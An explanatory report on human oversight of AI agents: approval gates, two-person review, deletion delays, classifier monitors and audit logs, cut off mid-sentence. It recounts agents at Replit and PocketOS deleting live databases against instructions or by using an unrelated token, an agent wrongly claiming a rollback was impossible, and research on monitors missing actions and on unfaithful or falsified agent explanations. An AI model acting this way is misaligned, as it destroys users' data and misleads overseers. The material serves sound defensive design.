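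Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reported the reset alongside Amazon's denial of the senior sign-off rule. The reset is compatible with that denial because it applied to changes based on the importance of the system, regardless of whether an AI had helped. It required two reviewers besides the author, so it was also dual authorisation.

Whether a second reviewer is worth paying for depends on how many changes they read. Suppose each of the 335 systems has 20 critical changes a week, and one extra review takes half an hour of an engineer's time at $150 an hour. With these invented figures, the extra reviews would cost about $6.5 million over 13 weeks. If each lost order costs Amazon $2 in profit, the 5 March outage cost $12.6 million. The extra reviews would be worth the money if they had at least a 52% chance of preventing one outage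 of that size. This estimate leaves out the cost of releasing every change later and counts orders as lost even if customers placed them the next day.

The 90 days would have ended in June 2026, and Amazon doesn't appear to have published any results. Even a fall in outages would be hard to interpret. The reset followed an unusually bad week, so outages would probably have fallen even without it, and engineers may simply have made fewer changes while the rules were strict.

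Bishop (2026) reported in November, in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI writes*, that Amazon had revised its engineering guidelines to emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use. Managers had previously set a goal of 80% weekly use of AI coding tools and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The new guidelines may reduce the pressure to use an agent where it is a poor fit. But Bishop also described an AWS team taking an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week, so Amazon still values speed.

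### Two deleted databases

Amazon at least had colleagues available to review a change. In two other incidents, agents deleted the live databases of much smaller customers.

The first deletion was in July 2025 at Replit, a company whose agent builds and runs apps from plain-language instructions. *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, by danilchenko, lists it among four deletions of production data in ten months. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software founders, had told the agent to make no further changes (a code freeze). By his account at the time, the agent ran a database command anyway and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that a rollback couldn't restore the records, but he tried one and it worked.

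The agent could do this alone because the freeze was only an instruction in a chat and did not change the agent's access to the live database. Requiring approval for commands that alter live data would have stopped it even with Lemkin as the only approver, since he had already said no. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and live databases, so that an agent's mistakes during development would affect only test data.

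PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The company's founder, Crane, identifies the agent in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy of the system, when a credential didn't match. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that it looked for a fix by itself, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database, all in nine seconds.

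The token belonged to Railway, the company hosting the database. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its set-up process didn't make clear which to choose. A token limited to the staging environment couldn't have deleted the live database, so no approval would have been needed to protect it.

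An approval gate inside Cursor might have helped less than it seems, because the agent deleted the database with an ordinary web request, which programmers use for many harmless purposes. An approver would have had to notice the word "volumeDelete" and know which database the long identifier beside it referred to. Railway's system was a better place for a gate, because it could have shown the database's name and required a second confirmation.

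Recovery was slower than at Replit. The deletion also appeared to remove the backups, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. Railway first indicated it couldn't recover the data but later restored it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Abdelwahab says the backups only looked unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. PocketOS's customers were without their booking systems for a day or more.

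### Making deletions wait 48 hours

Railway already had a delay that could have spared PocketOS most of the damage. Database deletions made through Railway's website took effect after 48 hours, and customers could cancel them until then. But requests sent directly from other software, as the agent's was, took effect immediately and couldn't be undone.

Railway has since extended this veto window to all deletions, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. It had left the direct route without a delay because customers' automated scripts relied on immediate execution. An approval gate could have kept those scripts waiting overnight for a person, whereas with a delay they can schedule a deletion and carry on. The delay also needs no second person, so it is far more useful than dual authorisation to someone like Lemkin who is building an app alone.

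How soon somebody notices depends on what the agent deletes. The loss of a booking database is obvious within minutes because customers complain. But if an agent deletes an old archive at 6 pm on a Friday, the window closes at 6 pm on Sunday, possibly before anyone is back at work. A message to the account owner when the window opens would help, as long as it goes somewhere the agent can't read or delete it.

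Railway's 48-hour delay applies to deleting a volume, the storage on which a database sits, so Abdelwahab's claim that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is true only of that kind of deletion. An agent with the database's password could still empty every table without deleting the volume, which is closer to what happened to Lemkin. The delay would not start, and the customer would depend on backups. The delay is also a drawback when a customer urgently wants data deleted, for example after storing medical records in the wrong place.

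### Whether reviewers can keep up

Deletions are rare enough to wait two days, but companies release code changes constantly, and an agent can write them faster than a senior engineer can read them. Critics say senior review would become a bottleneck. Queueing theory supports this, because waiting times rise very steeply as reviewers approach full capacity.

Suppose a senior engineer can review *c* changes a day and *a* changes arrive each day, where changes arrive at random times and reviews vary in length. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(*c* − *a*) days. The table shows this time for a reviewer who can handle ten changes a day.

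| Changes arriving per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.6 | 2.5 days |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit |

If changes rise by 20%, from 8 to 9.6 a day, the wait becomes five times as long. Requiring two reviewers for each change doubles the work for the same staff, so reviewers who each handled five changes a day would immediately reach their limit.

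In *AI-Assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers by Increasing Maintenance Burden*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects after the launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Less experienced contributors produced more code. Core developers, whose time was scarcest, reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less original code.

*The AI Productivity Paradox* (Faros AI, 2025) found a much larger effect in data from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes, and review time per change rose by 91%. If reviewers spent all of that time reading, total review work would be about 3.8 times as high, but much of it is probably waiting, so the increase in work is likely smaller. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in other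 ways.

The only evidence about Amazon itself is anecdotal. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes a *Financial Times* interview in which a longstanding employee called the daily workload "untenable". Amazon had by then laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, but it denies that the job cuts led to more outages.

The bottleneck objection is convincing against the sign-off rule that the press reported. If Amazon met its goal of 80% weekly use, AI would have assisted a large share of changes, and senior engineers would spend their days reading minor edits by junior colleagues. Engineers in a hurry would also have a reason not to mention using AI. Worse, tired reviewers miss more bad changes. If overload raised each reviewer's chance of missing one from 20% to 50%, two reviewers with mistakes correlated at 0.5 would both miss 37.5% of bad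 changes, compared with 20% for a single unhurried reviewer.

The objection is weaker against requiring two reviewers for the 335 most important systems, because the company can choose how many changes the rule covers. The company can also reduce the reviewers' work. Reviewers don't need to read a proposed deletion closely if the data can still be recovered days later, and access tokens with narrower permissions would keep an agent with a staging task out of the live database.

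## Approval gates in agent software

Kiro and the agent at PocketOS could delete live systems because they had credentials that allowed it. A prompt asking for approval does little to prevent this if the agent can go ahead without an answer. An approval gate therefore moves the credential from the agent to a separate program, which uses it only for actions that an authorised person has approved.

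### From proposal to confirmed effect

Suppose an agent in an accounts department needs to pay $4,000 to a supplier, Marlow Paper. It submits a proposal containing the amount, the invoice and the recipient's account number, and then stops. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) makes this safeguard depend on "credential confinement", meaning that only the program behind the gate can log in to the bank. The paper notes that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent there could bypass the gate.

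A separate component then classifies the proposal. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order: refuse anything on a list of forbidden actions, allow anything on a list of low-risk ones, and send the rest, including any action nobody anticipated, to a person. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises using fixed rules for this step rather than a language model that has read the same material as the agent. An invoice whose hidden instructions misled the agent could also lead such a model to classify the payment as routine.

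The approver needs to see what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them, typically because the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For the payment, a useful screen would show the full account number, whether Marlow has used that account before, and whether the bank can recall the money. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests showing whether an action is recoverable. These facts should come from the bank and the supplier records. AWS recommends that reviewers also see the agent's reasoning, but a well-written explanation can make a bad payment look sensible.

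When the approver says yes, the software ties the approval to a fingerprint of the payment. To make the fingerprint, it writes the payment in a standard form and runs it through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different string. With a modern 256-bit hash, the chance that two different payments share a fingerprint is negligible. The approval record contains the fingerprint, the approver's identity and an expiry time. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the permission should work only once and that someone should be able to revoke it before it is used.

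Just before paying, the program behind the gate recomputes the fingerprint of the payment it is about to send. It also checks that the approval hasn't expired and that the conditions still hold, for example that the invoice is still unpaid and the account has enough money. If any check fails, the program blocks the payment and asks for a new decision. AWS normally advises blocking the action if nobody answers in time, too.

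The program then sends the payment and asks the bank whether it went through. If the connection drops before the bank replies, the program can't tell whether the money has moved. Bindschaedler and colleagues have it retry with an identifier derived from the approval record, so that the bank can recognise the repeated request and pay only once. This works only if the bank supports such identifiers.

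Nobody has yet shown that this full procedure reduces accidents. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their version on artificial workflow plans and 271,035 records of past work, not on a live approval system. Wu and colleagues, who include employees of a security company, built a small prototype for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission produced exactly one test payment.

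### When two people must approve

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave multi-person approval out of their design, but most of its steps extend to it easily. The classifier would have to decide who is eligible to approve an action, as well as whether the action needs human approval. As with code changes, it should exclude the employee who gave the agent the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends also excluding anyone who benefits from the output they are approving, such as a salesperson whose commission depends on it.

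Both approvers should see the same proposal, and neither should see the other's answer before giving their own. The software stores two approvals from different people, each with the same proposal fingerprint. If the second approver corrects the amount of a payment, both people have to approve it again, because otherwise only one of them has seen the payment that goes out.

Requiring two approvals makes expiry more awkward. If approvals last four hours and one manager approves at 9 am, a colleague who approves at 4 pm is too late, and the manager has to review the request again. A longer expiry period avoids this but leaves more time for conditions to change. For payments, it is probably better to notify both people at once than to let approvals last for days.

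A refusal by either reviewer should end the proposal. If the agent can keep resubmitting it to new pairs, even good reviewers will eventually approve it. For example, if each pair independently has a 4% chance of approving a bad payment, the chance that at least one of five pairs approves it is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. The gate should detect repeated proposals and show reviewers the earlier refusal.

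### A payment whose recipient changes

At 10 am two managers approve the $4,000 payment to Marlow Paper. At 10.20 the agent reads an email, apparently from Marlow, that gives new bank details, and the agent updates the payment to match. The program behind the gate is ready to pay at 10.30. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened.

| | Approved at 10 am | Ready to send at 10.30 am |
|---|---|---|
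| Supplier | Marlow Paper | Marlow Paper |
| Amount | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Account | Ending 7731 | Ending 2094 |
| Fingerprint | 5c1e | b970 |

The fingerprints differ, so the program blocks the payment. The agent has to submit a new proposal, and the screen should clearly show that the account is new. Either manager can then phone Marlow on a number the company already had, not the one in the email.

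The same gate fails if the managers approve "pay invoice 118 to Marlow Paper" and the program looks up the account number only when it pays. The agent could change the supplier's record in between without changing the fingerprint of the approved text. To prevent this, the program should look up the account number before asking for approval and include it in the fingerprint. The company should also treat changing a supplier's bank details as a high-impact action with its own gate.

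Binding doesn't help if the email arrives at 9.50. The managers would then see the fraudster's account from the start, and the gate would let the payment they approved go through. Wu and colleagues state that their scheme doesn't establish whether the evidence behind a decision is true.

### An audit of agent frameworks

Most companies use an agent framework rather than build their own gate. The framework runs the model, pauses it for approval and resumes it afterwards. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether approving or rejecting an action in such systems has the effect the person intended.

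The researchers checked that a rejected action never happened and that an approved action was completed within a set number of turns. The second check is necessary because a program that never does anything would pass the first. They looked at the resulting database records instead of relying on the agent's claim to have finished. All actions took place in copies or simulated services.

The main test used 100 shop tasks, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Each of three models did every task twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection.

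| Model | Approved tasks completed | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The models left seven of the 300 approved tasks unfinished, and none did anything that the user had refused. With 100 attempts per model, each model's true rate of disobeying rejections could still be as high as 3.7%. In one unfinished task, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one of two approved orders and then asked again about the other. In another, it told the customer about a price difference and asked them to confirm, which is arguably what it should have done. The models left 68 of a further 3,300 approved tasks unfinished, or about 2%.

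Restating the exact approved action in the message raised the number of tasks GPT-6.1-Sol completed from 142 to 150, out of a matched set of 150. The restatement doesn't seem to have helped Claude Haiku 5.5, which completed 144 of 150 (96%) with it and 490 of 500 (98%) without it. Deng and colleagues treat the rewording as a way to locate the problem, not as a general fix.

The frameworks lost far more approved work than the models did. When an agent in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) proposed two cancellations at once and the user approved both in one reply, only one went through, in all three tasks and with all three models. Both went through when the approvals arrived separately or one after the other, so developers can avoid the problem by sending each approval on its own.

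In CrewAI, another framework, 336 of 672 approved actions never ran after the workflow paused and resumed. All 672 rejected actions stayed blocked. CrewAI had saved each approval but no longer listed the approved step as waiting to run. When the researchers fixed this fault in a copy of the software, all 672 approved actions ran. The tests repeated 42 proposals in the kinds of parallel workflow where the fault occurs, so they don't show how often CrewAI users lose approved actions in practice.

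Whether an approved action can be safely lost depends on the action. If the managers at the paper company's customer approve the cancellation of a duplicate payment and the framework drops the cancellation, $4,000 leaves the account. Confirming the effect at the end of the procedure would catch this, as long as the software has a record of which approved actions to check.

Deng and colleagues also tested bank transfers in the Agno framework. In one set of tests, the user approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the transfer still went through in all four approved cases. In another set, the user sent a follow-up message withdrawing an approved transfer and approving a different one, but the old transfer still went through in all four cases. The first problem can be fixed by rechecking the condition at the moment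 of payment, and the second by having a withdrawal cancel the stored approval directly. If the withdrawal is only text for the agent to read, the payment may go out before the agent reads it.

The last part of the audit covered n8n, a tool for building automated workflows by connecting steps on a screen. From 5,606 public workflows, the researchers selected 100 whose approval steps they could interpret. They could fairly compare an approval with a rejection in 59 of them. A rejection stopped the action in 55 of those 59. The other four went ahead despite the rejection: one sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production, one published a social media post, and one marked the rejected item as approved. The first three never checked the reviewer's answer. The failure rate was 6.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 16%, though the sample doesn't represent n8n workflows in general.

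Changing one word, from "Approved" to "Pending", fixed the fourth workflow. The other three need a step that reads the approver's answer before acting. All four had passed a check that an approval step was present, so an auditor who only looks for a gate in the diagram would miss the faults. Running each workflow twice on test data, once with each answer, would have exposed them all in a few minutes.

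### Why people stop reading the prompts

Even a gate that works perfectly depends on the person reading the request. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%.

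Neither figure proves that users were careless, because most commands are harmless. If 1% were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99%. An experiment in the August article provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

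People call this decline approval fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. But practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described similar behaviour, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

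By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A broad rule does the opposite of approval binding, because one decision covers actions that nobody has thought of yet. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command or resource, and either excluding high-risk actions or asking again at intervals.

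### Replacing most prompts with a classifier

Anthropic's response was "auto mode", in which software replaces most of the approval prompts. It became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. For nearly everything else, a language model classifier blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

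AWS warns against relying on this kind of classifier, but Anthropic reduces the risk by restricting its input to the user's messages and the agent's commands. The input excludes web pages and files that the agent has read, which could contain an attacker's instructions, and the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to a wrong decision.

The classifier has a fast filter that flags anything suspicious and a slower second stage that reasons about the flagged actions. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real commands by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

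| | Harmless commands blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check makes the tool much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A fingerprint avoids this mistake because it doesn't require interpretation.

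In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside stress test summarised in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the classifier missed most of the risky actions in deliberately ambiguous cases.

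Auto mode therefore looks better than a tired person clicking through hundreds of prompts, but it may well be worse than a careful person reading five of them. Anthropic seems to agree, since it still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

### Amazon's argument against approving everything

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, questioned human approval as a general safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he argued that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them with hospital nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but miss a real one after weeks of false alarms.

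His alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, logs record which employee it was working for, and whoever deployed it is responsible for what it does. Amazon combines this with limits on each agent's permissions and a ban on some destructive actions. In December, Swami Sivasubramanian of AWS made a similar case in Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in*, saying that people should set the limits and leave repetitive checking to software. AWS had just announced Greenlight, a product that enforces such limits, so the company could gain from this argument.

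Brandwine is right about volume, and Anthropic's experiment supports him. But accountability begins after the damage is done, so Amazon could blame an engineer for the Kiro incident only once the system was down. The permission limits prevent harm, but a company can't ban every high-impact action, because someone occasionally has to delete a database or pay a large invoice.

The usual response is to require approval only for the few high-impact actions. AWS's guidance says that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping, and it reserves the strictest approval for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Microsoft researchers had already taken this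 approach in *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a prototype that requires approval for high-stakes actions and tries to interrupt the user as little as possible.

Sending reviewers only some of an agent's actions can be safer as well as less work, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, two of them dangerous. A reviewer who has to approve all 200 catches 10% of the dangerous ones, or 0.2 a day. If a filter instead sends the reviewer only ten actions, including one of the two dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 80% of the dangerous actions they see, that stops 0.8 a day, even though the filter missed half. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the more general point that, because reviewers tire, safety is highest when they review only some of the actions.

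The calculation assumes that people read more carefully when they have less to read. Some of Anthropic's data fits this assumption. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans probably need changing more often than single commands, so attention can't explain the whole difference.

Cutting the number of prompts may be necessary for careful review, but it evidently doesn't guarantee it. In the user study in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote their own rules about when the agent should ask them. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task than other participants did, but approved more of those actions. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead in their group.

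### What oversight costs

In McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an agent that does a customer-service task in banking, and the model's usage charges make up another 20 to 25%. The oversight figure is widely repeated. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a November 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB, used it to argue that banks should test what each human checkpoint achieves.

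The figure covers only one kind of agent in a heavily regulated industry, and McKinsey gives no sample size. It leaves out fixed costs such as computing infrastructure. It also covers oversight in general, which can include checking work afterwards, so it doesn't measure the cost of approval gates alone. McKinsey says usage charges can be significant for tasks such as writing code, which would reduce the share spent on people.

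Oversight can be a high share of an agent's cost and still be a small amount of money. In another McKinsey example, an agent that signs up 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000, or $2 per additional customer. If oversight is 70 to 75% of that $2, it costs about $1.50 per customer. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs when banks take on new customers, so each review would cost roughly $7 to $15, or several minutes of an expert's time. This estimate combines figures from different examples, so it is only reliable to an order of magnitude. McKinsey also estimates that agents can cut the full cost of opening an account from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even with two to four teams of people overseeing them.

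Two reviews at $15 each would add less than 1% to a $4,000 payment, but they would cost more than a $20 refund. This is another reason to limit approval gates to high-stakes actions.

### Planted test requests

Companies often judge a checkpoint by how frequently people object. In the AWS conference talk *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems*, the speakers listed a falling rate of human corrections as one sign that a checkpoint is ready for automation. But corrections also fall when reviewers stop reading, so approval records alone can't show whether the agent has improved or the reviewers have become less attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends watching for a decline in corrections as a possible sign of weakening oversight.

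A company can test whether a reviewer refuses bad requests by planting one in their ordinary work and recording the decision, as Anthropic did with its testers. Approving a planted request must have no effect. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the prompt changed, so no dangerous command could run. In the payment system, the program behind the gate could keep a list of the planted requests' fingerprints and never pay a request that matches one.

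A planted request that differs from a real invoice by a single digit in the account number shows whether the reviewer compares the details, whereas an obviously absurd payment shows only whether they are paying any attention. The company should also track how many legitimate requests each reviewer refuses, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted one.

A reviewer's catch rate is hard to measure if only a few actions reach the gate. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted test requests scores 90%, but their true rate could be between about 70% and 97%. At one planted request a week, getting those 20 results would take nearly five months. Planting requests more often would give an answer sooner but add to the reviewer's workload, and reviewers who expect a test every day may read more carefully than usual.

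Giving the same planted requests to two approvers also shows how much the second one adds. In Anthropic's experiment with human testers and a classifier, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so 110 got past both. By the earlier formula for unequal checkers, the correlation between their mistakes was about 0.09. The testers' mistakes were therefore nearly independent of the classifier's, but the testers added little as second approvers because they missed 86% of the commands. With the same correlation, a reviewer who missed only 20% would have reduced the number that got past both from 110 to about 35.

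## The record left for auditors

Planted requests measure how carefully people approve actions, but they don't show why a particular deletion or payment went ahead. An auditor who investigates months later has only what the software and the approvers recorded at the time. In July 2026, Singapore's central bank and eight companies proposed what that record should contain when an AI agent acts for a financial firm.

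### Singapore's framework for financial agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists SAFR's partners as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. SAFR has no legal force. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and it doesn't anticipate future rules. Asked about making SAFR mandatory, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong made no commitment, Fintech News Singapore reported.

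Under SAFR, an agent can't act until software has checked its proposal. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the proposal as a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports it. The software first confirms the agent's identity against a register. It then compares the action with the firm's rules, which can come from regulation, company policy or the customer's instructions, and chooses one of four outcomes.

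| Outcome | What happens to the action |
|---|---|
| Deny | It doesn't go ahead |
| Escalate | It waits for a person to approve it |
| Observe | It goes ahead, flagged for review |
| Auto-execute | It goes ahead |

In *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), the choice between responses such as "escalate" and "observe" depends on five factors: reversibility, the amount of money, the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and how unusual the action is. "Escalate" is an approval gate. "Observe" lets the action take effect at once, so it is neither a gate nor a veto window, and a later audit may be the first time a person looks at the action.

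The white paper criticises how firms escalate actions today. Boksic, whose company sells software for recording this kind of traffic, quotes the paper as describing "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. SAFR's log would hold the envelope as the agent submitted it, the authority behind the action, the rules the software applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. The list doesn't mention the human approver's reason, though "basis" could include it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* explicitly advises logging the reviewer's identity, reason and time for every decision.

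The log is also reliable only if the firm knows who is acting. In November 2026 MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned that a bank can't tell whether an agent has a customer's full authority or is following its instructions. According to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol that would show the bank whom the agent represents and what it may do. Without such a protocol, if a customer gives an agent their password, the bank's log may show only that the customer logged in.

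### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's logging rules are binding but cover fewer systems than SAFR. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor it in use. SAFR covers both systems that decide whether someone is creditworthy, which are high-risk under the Act, and agents that pay a company's invoices, which generally aren't.

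For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the log to show at least when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result under Article 14(5). The log doesn't have to include either person's reasons, the time of each answer, or the similarity score they saw. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from a log that records only this minimum whether the second person simply copied the first.

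Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial firms must keep them with the records that financial law already requires. For face identification and credit scoring, these duties start on 2 December 2027, the same day as the two-person rule.

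The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. In March 2019, Michigan police ran a face search that matched Robert Williams, and Detroit police wrongly arrested him in January 2020. An organisation following the minimum could have deleted the log of that search about four months before Williams had any reason to ask for it.

### The agent's reason, the approver's reason and the evidence

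A record can hold the agent's stated reason, each approver's reason, and the evidence the approvers saw, and it should keep these separate because they can conflict. Suppose an agent proposes deleting old customer accounts because they have passed the retention period. The approver agrees, believing the screen shows 400 accounts, but the deletion removes 40,000. The screen may have shown the wrong number, the approver may have misread it, or the selection may have changed afterwards. An entry reading "old accounts, approved" fits all three explanations. To find out which is right, the auditor needs a saved copy of the screen, since the database will look different by then.

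Public descriptions of agents explain what the agent did much better than who checked it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers and technical documents in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026). Of these, 37 clearly described activity records, but only six clearly showed where someone could stop an action. Four clearly described an independent check of the result, and one clearly described how affected people could challenge it. The study deliberately selected documents with a lot of technical detail. It covered only public material, so companies may well have controls that they haven't published.

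Shi and DiFranzo also argue that a log is only evidence, and that accountability needs someone who can question the organisation and require it to correct its mistakes. If an agent cancels the wrong passenger's ticket, the airline may have a complete technical log while the passenger has no reference number to quote in a complaint.

### Why an agent's stated reason may be wrong

A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and the explanation is not guaranteed to match whatever led to the action. Researchers test whether it does by adding hints to questions. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint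 had very probably caused the switch, and an accurate explanation would mention the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so an auditor shouldn't trust an explanation more because it is detailed.

Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When models had to work through several steps to use a cue, their reasoning almost always revealed it. But a cue as simple as a new account number in an email can mislead a payment agent, which can copy the number without working through any steps.

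Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether newer models could shape their reasoning on request, for example by solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answer. This helps auditors who can read the reasoning, because a model that can't easily control its reasoning probably can't easily doctor it either, though it could still leave out a cue unintentionally. However, the stated reason in an approval record is usually part of the final answer, where the model has much more control. Some AI companies also give customers only a summary of the reasoning.

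An attacker can also tamper with the explanation. Boksic reports that the SAFR white paper warns of hidden instructions that make an agent submit a false but consistent account of the steps it took. How far a firm can check that account depends on how it installs SAFR. According to Fintech News Singapore, the agent can write the governance record itself, or a gateway can intercept the agent's outgoing requests. The gateway records each request independently but cannot establish the agent's reason for making it.

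It is useful to keep both the agent's account of its actions and the gateway's log, so that auditors can compare them. If the agent claims to have checked a supplier's account number against the register, but the gateway logged no request to the register, the claim is false. The comparison would not catch a false reason for a real request. An auditor should therefore treat the agent's reason as a claim to test, and rely more on the evidence and on what the approvers wrote.

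### Making the record hard to change

The software should timestamp each approver's reason, so an auditor can confirm that the reason came before the action. It should also hide each approver's reason from the other, just as it hides their answers. Otherwise the second approver may paraphrase the first, and the auditor will wrongly count the second reason as independent support.

The agent should have no credentials for the log either, so that only the program behind the gate can add entries. That program should act only after the log confirms that it has stored the entry. If the log crashes, deletions will then stop instead of going unrecorded.

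An administrator could still edit an entry later. A hash chain makes this detectable by including the previous entry's fingerprint in each new one. If E₂ is the text of the second entry, F₁ is the fingerprint of the first and H is the hash function, then

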